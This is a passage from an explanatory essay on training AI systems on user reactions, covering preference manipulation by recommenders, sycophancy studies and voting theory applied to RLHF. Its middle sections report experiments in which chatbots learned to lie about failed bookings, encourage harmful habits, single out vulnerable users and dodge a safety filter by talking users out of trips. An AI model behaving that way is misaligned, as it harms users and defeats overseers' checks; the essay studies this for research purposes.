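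The researchers found that they could avoid much of this by putting the less hostile of two equally wanted posts first. The researchers chose that rule, not the users. With a larger pool of posts, users might also have chosen civil ones from the other side. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone.

Asking people what they want is not enough by itself. On Twitter, users' stated preferences revealed a problem that engagement data had hidden. In the Microsoft study, stated opinions were misleading, and the benefit showed only in the quality of the finished work.

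### Which reactions to rely on

How far a developer can rely on a reaction depends on what it wants to learn:

| Reaction | Good evidence of | Main source of error | Useful check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer's edit | What the code needed in that project | Habits of one programmer or company | Later faults in the software |
| A complaint that gives a reason | A fault in that answer | Personal wishes that others don't share | Whether others who ask the same question agree |
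| A thumbs-up or heart | A pleasant moment | Who reacts, and the ends of conversations | Ratings from randomly chosen users |
| Continuing or returning | Use of the product | Impulse and habit | Asking later whether the time was well spent |

Users who edit code or explain what went wrong come closest to overseeing the model, at least for their own task. Hearts and return visits are too ambiguous to count as oversight, and the company has to decide most of what they mean.

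Random surveys would show how much the people who react differ from everyone else. Suppose a company asked 1,000 randomly chosen users about a certain kind of answer, and 60 percent were satisfied. If 6 percent of users copied such answers, the company would know that one in ten satisfied users copies them. ImplicitRM could then use this measured rate instead of an estimate. Some people ignore surveys just as they ignore buttons, so the company would also have to follow up with those who didn't respond.

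To check the effect of timing, a company could ask the same people about an answer right away and again a week later, when they know whether the cake rose or the bank accepted the business plan. The company should also measure the quality of the finished work where someone can judge it, because the participants in Microsoft's study could not have reported an improvement they never saw.

The most informative test would compare two versions of a model that differed only in whether reactions were part of the reward. Users would be randomly assigned to one version for a month or more, and the company would then compare their opinions and results as well as how much they used the model. Meta's heart experiment had the right design, because its versions differed only in the weight on hearts, but it used a reward model to estimate helpfulness. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o measured which answers people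 preferred and whether they came back, and Cursor's tests measured how often users kept edits and sent dissatisfied messages. Even a test lasting a month or more would have to account for the possibility that using the model might have changed what people wanted.

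## Whether training on reactions changes the people who react

An overseer's judgment of a model has to be independent of that model. If a chatbot changes what its users like, their approval may show only that it has changed them, and a company that trains on that approval will reward the chatbot for changing them. Even reactions that are honest, well timed and typical of all users could then be a poor test of the model, because the model helped form the tastes by which users judge it.

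### How influence raises the score

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on a user's reactions over $T$ messages. Training tries to make this total as large as possible:

$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(y_t, u_t)\right], \qquad u_{t+1} = f(u_t, y_t)$$

Here $y_t$ is the chatbot's answer at step $t$, $u_t$ is the user's state at that step (their tastes, beliefs and mood), $r$ is the score the developer gives the user's reaction, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything that might happen. The function $f$ describes how an answer changes the user. Developers usually leave $f$ out and treat users as fixed, but answers still change them. Each answer affects the total through the reaction it gets and by changing the state in which the user judges every later answer.

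*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. A recommender system scores −100 the first time it shows him one. But seeing it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one scores 100. If leaving him alone scores 0, the recommender breaks even after two conspiracy theories and is 100 points ahead after three.

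Training tries out different recommendations and makes those with high totals more likely. The sequence that converts Bob has a high total, so training can favor it even if the recommender has no plan to manipulate him and no representation of his beliefs. Carroll and colleagues therefore define an incentive to influence people without mentioning intentions. The incentive exists if every way of getting the highest score makes the user's preferences develop differently than they would have without the system.

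A developer could reward each answer only for the user's immediate reaction. This would remove the incentive to convert Bob, which takes three steps to become worthwhile, but not the incentive to use tricks that work at once. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but makes users trust later recommendations less, so a system that optimizes for immediate clicks will use it, while one with a longer horizon may not. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers can't rely on changing the horizon to remove every incentive to influence users.

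### Recommender systems that changed simulated users

Even a system that learns only from immediate reactions may change its users if someone keeps selecting the most successful version. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, point out that a click-prediction system can improve by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. They call an incentive hidden if the system learns as though the incentive did not exist, and they looked for changes in training that would reveal such incentives.

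In one test, a simple program repeatedly chose whether to give up half a point now for a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it only on its points from the current round, and with ordinary training it almost never made the sacrifice. They then trained many such programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the programs often learned to make the sacrifice, although each was still trained only on the current round. Programs that happened to make the sacrifice scored higher over time and were copied more.

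Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones. Copying the best programs made their predictions accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. The researchers tried moving each program to a different set of users at every step, so that it could not benefit from users it had changed. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

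Companies that choose between chatbots by A/B test are doing the same kind of selection. A company that keeps the version with the most return visits may be keeping the one that changed its users the most. But companies release far fewer versions than a computer can simulate, so any such effect may be small.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender to maximize clicks on 30 political articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. They gave the simulated users one weakness, based on research into social media: seeing articles from the other side made them more likely to click on articles from their own.

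With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, and in the second half it mostly showed them left-wing ones. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It had no similar phase of showing centrists articles they rarely clicked on, and it could not polarize them.

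An invented example shows how starting with right-wing articles can increase a left-leaning user's total clicks. The user clicks on 40 percent of left-wing articles and 10 percent of right-wing ones, so showing 30 left-wing articles gets 12 clicks on average. If showing eight right-wing articles first raises the rate for left-wing ones to 75 percent, the user clicks an average of 0.8 times on those eight and 16.5 times on the 22 left-wing articles that follow, or 17.3 times in all. Kasirzadeh and Evans call this "user tampering". They say a recommender exploits it if it ever makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect users' later preferences. A crude alternative that began with random articles got nearly as many clicks, but repeated training runs kept producing the polarizing strategy.

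### Estimating and penalizing the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate, before release, how a recommender would change its users' preferences, so that the developer can penalize the system for those changes. The method is to train a model on records of what past users saw and chose, use it to infer the users' changing preferences, and then simulate how those preferences would develop under a new recommender.

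To decide which changes are suspicious, they compare the result with two reference points: the user's preferences at the start, $u_0$, and the preferences the user would have developed with random recommendations, $u_t^{\text{rand}}$. They then train the recommender to maximize

$$\sum_t \Big[ r(x_t, u_t) + \nu_1\, r(x_t, u_0) + \nu_2\, r(x_t, u_t^{\text{rand}}) \Big]$$

where $x_t$ is the item the user chooses, $r$ is its value under the given preferences, and $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ set the strength of the correction. Converting a user no longer pays if the unconverted user would have hated the result. With all three terms weighted equally, the recommenders earned these average totals in simulation:

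| Recommender | Value to users as they became | Value by their starting preferences | Value by their preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, corrected | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The uncorrected far-sighted recommender scores best in the first column, the only one a company can observe by counting reactions, but users gained nothing from it when judged by their original preferences. These figures rely on knowing the simulated users' true preferences. A real company would have to estimate them. A corrected recommender trained on estimates did almost as well as one that used the true preferences, with a total of 15.52 across the three measures compared with 16.05.

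Both research teams built their simulated users so that changing them would increase the system's reward. Their experiments show that training can find such a strategy where one exists, but not how often one exists. Carroll and colleagues cite studies in which changing what real people saw altered their mood, beliefs or preferences. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much recommenders manipulate people's preferences in practice.

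### Chatbots trained to please simulated users

A chatbot has more ways to influence people than a recommender does, because it writes its own messages. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of training a chatbot on its users' approval. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's answers from the users' point of view. The researchers treated the best-rated conversations as thumbs-ups and the worst-rated as thumbs-downs, trained the chatbot on them, and repeated the process with new conversations.

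| Setting | What pleased the simulated user | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking about a personal problem, such as the temptation to use drugs | Support for the harmful wish | Encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that failed | Not hearing about the failure | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Asking whether to try something harmful for the first time | A good experience after doing it | Leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
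| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. It also appeared in Gemma 2 models, the largest of which had 27 billion parameters, compared with Llama's 8 billion.

In two of the four settings, users already wanted support for drug use or agreement about politics, and the chatbot learned to supply it. The other two settings come closer to the mechanism in the formula, where the model changes its judges. A user who was unsure about smoking tried it, enjoyed it, and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. A user who no longer wanted to travel had no reason to complain about a failed booking.

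Williams and colleagues then made most users in the personal-problem setting reward good advice. The rest rewarded encouragement, and background notes described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes while advising everyone else properly. It still did so when the notes didn't describe the vulnerable users as gullible.

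The other 98 percent of users can't outvote the vulnerable ones on harmful answers they never see. Suppose that a harmful answer raises a vulnerable user's rating by 4 points and lowers anyone else's by 4. A chatbot that treats everyone alike loses 3.84 points on average by giving harmful answers, so training discourages them. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart can give harmful answers only to vulnerable users and gain 0.08 points on average. The gain is tiny, but no low ratings from other users offset it.

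Paid annotators are less exposed to this because a model normally has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. Users reveal a lot about themselves as they talk, and chatbots with memory keep some of it. The same personal details that make users good judges of their own needs also let a model treat the most easily pleased users differently.

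Common safeguards did not reliably help. The researchers mixed in examples of safe behavior, up to three quarters of the training data, with little effect on the harm. They also had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training, which reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of traveling instead, which the filter was less likely to flag. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the trained chatbots often scored no worse than the original. When 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the scores didn't differ. Adding safe examples improved the scores even where the harmful behavior remained.

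The researchers also had a chatbot write out its reasoning before it answered. The reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer, so it doesn't prove an intention to manipulate. But a developer who reads the reasoning may find a kind-sounding explanation for the harmful advice.

The experiment used models that are small and old by 2026 standards, and its users were simulated. Williams and colleagues reply that their result holds as long as a few real people react as the simulated users did. That seems likely for flattery but less likely for the advice setting, which they call unrealistic.

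### Later experiments with simulated audiences

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen and Llama, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. They then measured five kinds of harmful content, such as misleading claims about products. All five became more common in both models, except for disinformation in Llama's social media posts. One trained version of Qwen beat the untrained model in 57.5 percent of contests for social media users' approval, while the share of its posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. For Llama, that share fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent even though its posts became more popular.

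El and Zou also tested the trained Llama model's sales pitches on real people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. Training on simulated reactions can therefore make a model more persuasive to humans. But misleading claims in those pitches rose only from 2.3 to 2.6 percent, so most people who preferred them were probably not responding to deception.

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of Williams's settings with 11 models of different sizes, making half of the simulated users vulnerable. When the chatbot acted as a therapist and its instructions described users' vulnerability, larger models exploited the vulnerable users less (a correlation of −0.84, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). When the chatbot was a general assistant and had to infer vulnerability from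 how people wrote, larger models exploited them more, with correlations of 0.81 for advice and 0.72 for politics. The larger models seem to have been better both at heeding an explicit warning and at noticing from a user's tone that the user wanted approval.

Earlier safety training protected some models. Two 7-billion-parameter models without it became about as harmful in the therapy setting as the smallest chatbots, while chatbots of the same size that had received it showed little or no exploitation. But a developer could not easily have predicted which models were at risk. One 4-billion-parameter model showed no sign of exploitation at first but ended up worse than two smaller ones. Of seven safety tests, only the one for sycophancy was useful for predicting the risk, mainly in the advice setting.

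The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues took the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations in each round, so a rare harmful answer could have a large effect if a user loved it. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five answers to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say. Meta's heart experiment compared four answers to each prompt, so it was closer to the second method. That is mildly reassuring, although the second method also produced harm.

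Simulated users are becoming a training tool as well as a research tool. *MIMESIS* (2026) develops them for training, but warns that a higher reward provides "no assurance that the learned behavior benefits users". Researchers are also developing tests for behavior that ordinary benchmarks miss. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) aims to measure and detect when AI assistants manipulate vulnerable people.

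### What sycophantic chatbots do to real people

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two preregistered experiments, with 1,604 participants in total, on whether a flattering chatbot changes its users' judgment. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's response that either took their side or reflected what most people thought of the case. In the other, participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds.

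*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a finding that sycophantic AI made people less willing to repair a relationship and more inclined to justify themselves, but also more trusting of the AI. This is a serious problem for a company that learns from user reactions, because a thumbs-up would record the participants' trust but not the harm to their judgment or their reduced willingness to apologize.

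Friends and relatives might correct such advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) studied people who repeatedly discussed personal dilemmas with a sycophantic AI. It found that the conversations changed how they approached their close relationships, and that dealing with other people came to feel harder and less satisfying. If so, users may turn away from the people who could tell them that the chatbot is wrong.

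*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* also found that people approved less of a candid assistant. Participants gave an objective assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most sycophantic one 4.47. They exchanged about the same number of messages with each, so a company that measured only conversation length would have seen little difference. Participants also changed their ratings of their own opinions in about 37 percent of discussions, although some of those changes may have been ordinary wavering.

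Deliberately manipulative framing by a language model also changed how participants behaved in *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026), a controlled study of 120 people. Appeals to authority worked best, and participants took longest to recover from them.

The human studies show that a sycophantic chatbot can change people's judgment and gain their trust, but the researchers did not train a new model on the participants' reactions. The simulations include that training, but with artificial users. OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update showed that real users' reactions can help make a chatbot more flattering. It is reasonable to expect these effects to combine, but the size of the combined effect in a deployed chatbot is unknown.

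### Which version of the user should judge

Even if a company could measure every change in its users, it would still have to decide which version of a user to serve. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget all that and order fast food. The assistant can't obey both the earlier Alice and the later one.

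Serving Alice's earlier preferences protects her from an assistant that would gain from changing her mind, but it also stops her from changing it for good reasons. A therapy chatbot that served the preferences its users had on the first day would go on supporting unhealthy habits of thought that they might have learned to question. Serving earlier preferences could also make users miserable. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy. If an assistant pushes him into that life, he will hate it, and an assistant that serves his earlier preferences will keep him there.

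The later self has hindsight, and people often learn from experience what is good for them. But if only the later self's judgment counts, an assistant can win approval through any influence that works. It could soothe Alice's worries about her health until she is sincerely content with fast food. Ordinary ratings already tend to reflect the later self's judgment, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may have already persuaded them.

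Letting each version of a person judge its own moment rewarded turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because the converted Bob made all the later judgments. The rule sounds like a fair compromise, and a recommender roughly follows it when it adds up clicks.

A developer might instead ask what the user would have wanted without the system. The 2022 method estimates this by simulating random recommendations. Nobody can observe those preferences, however, and they aren't necessarily better than the ones the user has now. If the developer goes further and forbids any influence on preferences, a tutor can't get a student interested in history and a therapy chatbot can't help someone want to stop drinking.

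The most attractive judge may be the user's informed self, meaning the user as they would be if they knew the relevant facts and had thought carefully. But somebody has to decide which facts are relevant and what the user would conclude after careful thought. If the developer decides, it becomes the overseer again while claiming to speak for the user. OpenAI's Model Spec reduces this risk by having the model raise the facts and leave the decision to the user, though earlier conversations may already have changed that user.

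Carroll and colleagues also propose a cautious rule that avoids choosing between the selves. The system may influence a user only if every version of that user would be at least as well off, by its own standards, as without the system:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta$$

Here $\theta$ is a version of the user, $\pi$ is the system's way of behaving, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is doing nothing, and $EU_\theta$ is the value that version expects. Among the options that pass, the developer picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another. The rule would allow a language lesson that both the beginner and the later speaker welcome. But Bob's two selves want opposite things, so the system couldn't do anything for him.

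Carroll and colleagues doubt that any formula will settle the matter. In Bob's case, the same numbers could describe a man who dislikes exercise until someone talks him into it, and most people would approve of that influence. The influence on people who still wanted GPT-4o after OpenAI had explained its flattery is harder to judge. Presumably few of them wanted a chatbot for a friend before they used it, and the model's manner helped create that wish. But friends generally make us want their company too, so how the attachment began doesn't prove it worthless.

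A company could test whether a model had changed its users by randomly assigning them to a version trained with users' reactions or one trained without them, then asking both groups to rate the same set of answers at the end. If the groups' ratings differed by more than chance would explain, the two versions had changed their users differently. The company would then know that it could not treat its regular users' approval as an independent check, but it would still have to decide which group to believe.

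## Whether many people's reactions add up to one intention

A chatbot's users share one model but want different things, so the company has to combine their reactions even if the chatbot hasn't changed their tastes and everyone honestly reports which answer was better for them. Training produces a single score that ranks answers, but there may be nobody who wants what that score rewards.

### A popular answer that hurts the average user

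Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot about a business idea like the soggy cereal café, and each compares an agreeing answer with a candid one. For 70 of them the idea is a joke, and the agreeing answer leaves them 1 unit better off than the candid one would. The other 30 are about to invest their savings, and the agreeing answer leaves them 5 units worse off. These invented numbers assume that we can weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Everyone votes for the answer that is better for them.

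The agreeing answer wins by 70 votes to 30. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability, so training looks for the difference that gives 70 percent:

$$\sigma(r_A - r_C) = 0.7 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r_A - r_C = \ln\frac{70}{30} = 0.85$$

Here $r_A$ is the score of the agreeing answer, $r_C$ is the score of the candid one, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The average effect of the agreeing answer on users is

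$$\frac{70 \times 1 + 30 \times (-5)}{100} = -0.8$$

The reward therefore favors an answer that makes the average user worse off, although nobody lied or made a mistake. A vote records which answer a person prefers but not how strongly, so a loss of 5 counts the same as a gain of 1.

Uneven voting makes this worse. Suppose 4 percent of the pleased users vote but only 1 percent of the harmed ones do, perhaps because most of them discover the harm months later, when the café closes. On average, 100 users then cast 2.8 votes for the agreeing answer and 0.3 for the candid one. The agreeing answer gets about 90 percent of the votes, and the gap between the scores grows to $\ln(2.8/0.3) = 2.23$.

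The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for departing from the original model. For each question, training makes this quantity as large as possible:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) \;-\; \lambda \sum_y \pi(y) \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

The trained model gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$, and the original model gave it with probability $\pi_0(y)$. The first sum is the average score. The second is zero if the model hasn't changed and grows as it departs from the original, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the solution, which multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\lambda}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With two answers, the odds become

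$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(C)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(C)} \times e^{(r_A - r_C)/\lambda}$$

If the original model gave both answers equally often, the first fraction on the right is 1. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the odds of the agreeing answer are then 5.4 to 1 if everyone votes and 87 to 1 if voting is uneven.

| | Everyone votes | 4% of pleased and 1% of harmed users vote |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the agreeing answer | 70% | 90% |
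| Gap between the scores | 0.85 | 2.23 |
| Chance of the agreeing answer after training | 84% | 99% |
| Average change for users, compared with the original model | −0.28 | −0.39 |

Training has turned a 70 percent majority into 84 percent of the answers. A penalty weight of 1 would have reproduced the 70–30 split, and a weight of 0.1 would have made the agreeing answer almost certain. The developer chooses that weight without any say from users.

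*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) applies the same formula to answers that agree with a user's false belief and answers that correct it. Training makes agreement more common if $e^{r/\lambda}$ is higher on average for the agreeing answers. This average gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few agreeing answers with very high scores can make agreement more common even if most of the others score poorly. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed. If it had agreed with the café owners only 1 percent of the time, training would raise that to 5 percent if everyone voted and 47 percent with uneven voting.

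### Hidden differences and the Borda count

The reward model in this example receives the question and the answers, but not whether the person has savings at stake, so it can't distinguish the two kinds of user. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls such missing information "hidden context". One example in the paper is a chatbot for college applicants, whose developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an American grant for students from low-income families. Most customers come from richer families and would rather see something else, so training teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This slightly improves the service for the majority, but poorer students may not learn how they could afford college.

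A better way of analyzing the votes would not solve this. If the 30 investors each lost 1 unit from the agreeing answer instead of 5, the average user would gain 0.4, but the vote would still be 70 to 30. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method relying only on comparisons can always rank answers by their average value to users. Ordinary reward learning gets the order right if hidden differences between people spread their opinions of every answer in the same way, but the café and Pell Grant examples don't meet that condition.

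They also prove that reward learning ranks answers by a voting rule called the Borda count, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda count is the average share of votes it wins against the alternatives:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

Here $m$ is the number of answers and $P(a \succ b)$ is the share of people who prefer $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, with every pair equally common, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Training stops adjusting an answer's score when its predicted win rate, averaged over its rivals, matches its actual average win rate. An answer that wins more on average therefore ends up with a higher score.

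The Borda count always agrees with the majority when there are two answers, but it may not when there are three. The numbers in the following example come from one of Siththaranjan's proofs, and the tones of voice are added. Of 100 users, 60 prefer a blunt tone, then a warm one, then a formal one. Another 30 prefer warm, then formal, then blunt, and the last 10 prefer formal, then warm, then blunt.

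| Tone | Votes against the other two | Borda count | Average value to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 60 against warm, 60 against formal | 60% | 6.0 |
| Warm | 40 against blunt, 90 against formal | 65% | 2.8 |
| Formal | 40 against blunt, 10 against warm | 25% | 2.0 |

A majority prefers the blunt option to either alternative, and in this case it also has the highest average value, because it is worth 10 units to the 60 people who like it. But reward learning ranks the warm option first. The best-fitting scores put warm ahead of blunt by 0.15, a gap that implies 54 percent of users prefer warm to blunt, when only 40 percent do.

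The Borda count can be a sensible rule because it tends to choose answers that most people find acceptable over answers that a narrow majority loves and everyone else dislikes. Here, 40 of the users don't benefit from a blunt tone. Halpern and colleagues note the usual objection that the rule favors bland answers over distinctive ones.

The result also depends on which answers the chatbot happened to write, which is harder to defend. If nobody had compared the formal answer with anything, blunt would have won by 60 to 40. Blunt would also have won if the chatbot had written two more versions of the warm answer that users liked just as much. The warm answer would then tie with each of its copies, lowering its Borda count to 57.5 percent. Chatbots often write several versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight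 to answers that closely resemble others, but the developer has to decide how similar two answers must be for it to apply.

### What voting theory rules out

Replacing the Borda count with another rule would not remove every problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining people's rankings into a group ranking can always meet three modest conditions. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's ranking of two options should depend only on how people rank those two. No one person's ranking should decide everything. The Borda count violates the second condition, since the formal answer affects how the group ranks blunt against warm.

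Majority preferences can also form a cycle, even when each user's ranking is consistent. Suppose a third of users rank three tones, from best to worst, as blunt, warm, formal; a third rank them warm, formal, blunt; and a third rank them formal, blunt, warm. Two thirds then prefer blunt to warm, two thirds prefer warm to formal, and two thirds prefer formal to blunt. A reward model has to give each tone a single score, so it scores all three the same and predicts a tie in each comparison. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain at scale if preferences are general enough. Users who broadly agree would produce fewer cycles.

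*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats results like Arrow's as a warning for RLHF, but not as decisive. An election has to choose one winner for everyone, while a chatbot can vary its answers or adapt them to the person asking.

In 2024, several position papers urged AI developers to learn from voting theory, including two that *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) cites. The same year, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, Ge and colleagues proved that common ways of fitting a reward model can violate even unanimity, which means the model may score one answer above another even when everyone prefers the second.

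This can happen because a real reward model has to score answers by features they share, rather than each one separately, so that it can score answers nobody has rated. In a simplified example, a reward model measures only friendliness, and the friendlier answer wins most comparisons. The model will then prefer an answer with a needless goodbye to the same answer without one, even if every user finds the goodbye annoying. Ge's proof covers reward models that add up weighted features, and Halpern and colleagues report that later work extended it to more flexible ones. Halpern and colleagues don't expect unanimity to be common, but they point out that every standard voting rule follows a unanimous preference.

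Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much value users can lose when a developer has only their comparisons. They assume that each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and that a number $\beta$ measures how reliably users choose the answer that is worth more to them. A method's "distortion" is the best average value that a model could have achieved, divided by the average value that the method does achieve, in the worst case. If each user makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

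$$D = \frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

If $\beta$ is 5, users choose an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 more than 99 percent of the time, and $D$ is about 2.5. Even with unlimited votes, any method may give users only about 40 percent of the value they could have had. The Borda count's worst case is between $D$ and $D^2$, which is about 6.4. If the developer also penalizes departures from the original model, the worst case for RLHF can grow exponentially with $\beta$. This can happen when the penalty narrows the choice to two answers that users seldom compared directly.

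These are worst cases, and ordinary results may be much better. But Gölz and colleagues point out that LM Arena, the public ranking that Sam Altman wanted ChatGPT to lead, combines its visitors' votes with the same formula. The top-ranked model may therefore be less useful to the average visitor than a lower-ranked one.

A method called Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee, $D$. It trains the chatbot to produce a mix of answers that wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other mix, without giving each answer a single score. If the majority's preferences form a circle, as in the example above, the chatbot would use each tone a third of the time. But Nash learning would not help the café's investors, because the candid answer loses to the only alternative by 70 to 30.

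A developer can also change the voting rule by changing the training loss. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design losses that correspond to different rules and set out which conditions each one satisfies. Developers may change the rule unintentionally, too. Many reduce several annotators' votes to the majority verdict before training, and Halpern and colleagues show that this replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many rivals they beat. The blunt tone would then win, so a small step in preparing the data can decide which users get the tone they want.

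### An assistant with several principals

Researchers sometimes describe an AI system that learns what a person wants as playing an "assistance game". Only the person knows the goal at first, but both do better if the assistant learns it, so the person has no reason to mislead it. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the game to several people, called principals. The assistant tries to maximize some combination of their interests, such as the sum, while each person pursues their own, so someone may gain by misleading the assistant.

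The 60 users who like the blunt tone best could do this by pretending to prefer formal to warm. Warm would then get only 30 percent of the votes against formal, and its Borda count would fall from 65 to 35 percent. Formal would rise to 55 percent, and blunt would win with 60 percent.

Fickinger and colleagues apply a theorem that Allan Gibbard proved in 1973 to cases where people care much more about what the assistant will do later than about the actions from which it learns. If the assistant's method involves no chance, everyone can have a strategy that is best regardless of what others do only if one person decides the outcome or only two outcomes are possible. The café's voters had no reason to lie because their vote had only two possible outcomes. Chatbot users may have a reason to lie, since a chatbot can give many more than two answers.

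The researchers also simulated two people who each showed an assistant a route across a grid. A person whose goals partly matched the other's did best by taking the route they actually preferred, but a person whose goals were quite different did better by taking another route to influence what the assistant learned.

People have less reason to mislead an assistant if they lose something by doing so. In a follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms*, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) show that people reveal their preferences honestly if they earn enough of the total reward through their own work. This is another advantage of learning from programmers' edits. A programmer who adds bad code to mislead a coding assistant is left with bad code, whereas a user who gives a false thumbs-up loses nothing. Most users don't plan to mislead an assistant and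 don't know how their reactions are counted, but a company that wanted chatbots to recommend its products would have a reason to find out.

### Whether a crowd can intend something

Gölz and colleagues describe the reward model as representing a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everyone's votes, though there may be no real person who has those preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that a formula can fit each individual's preferences and still not fit those of the population as a whole.

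For example, suppose that half of users choose at random among three answers, X, Y and Z. The other half choose X over Y 88 percent of the time, Y over Z 88 percent of the time, and X over Z 98 percent of the time. Each half fits the Bradley-Terry formula perfectly. In the combined votes, X beats Y and Y beats Z, each 69 percent of the time. A single user who followed the formula and made those choices would pick X over Z 83 percent of the time, but the combined figure is 74 percent. The reward model can only learn the closest fit, which describes neither half.

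Perhaps the crowd of users can intend something, even though a mythical user can't. Groups sometimes have intentions that none of their members hold, as with the company whose three majority votes led it to release a model that every reviewer would have held back. It makes sense to call the release the company's intention because its staff accept the voting rule, act on the result, and can change the rule if the result looks absurd.

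Some philosophers require a closer connection between the members. According to Michael Bratman, people share an intention to do something together if each of them intends that they do it, their plans fit together, and all of this is common knowledge among them. Two people painting a house together meet these conditions, unlike strangers who happen to paint the same fence on different days.

People who leave thumbs-ups don't share an intention in Bratman's sense, since most don't know what the others chose or that they are part of any joint activity. They don't form an organization like the company either. They never agreed to the Bradley-Terry formula used to combine their reactions, and they can't reconsider if it ranks the warm tone above the one that most of them prefer. The developer chooses the formula and can reconsider the result, so if the total expresses any group's intention, it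 is the developer's.

Much of a reward's consistency comes from the formula itself. This weakens a possible objection, that a reward counts as an intention because it steadily guides behavior toward a goal, whether or not anyone agreed to it. The formula gives each answer one number, so it always produces a consistent ranking, even if the majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The ranking can also reverse because the chatbot wrote two extra paraphrases, which would not normally change what a person or a committee wants.

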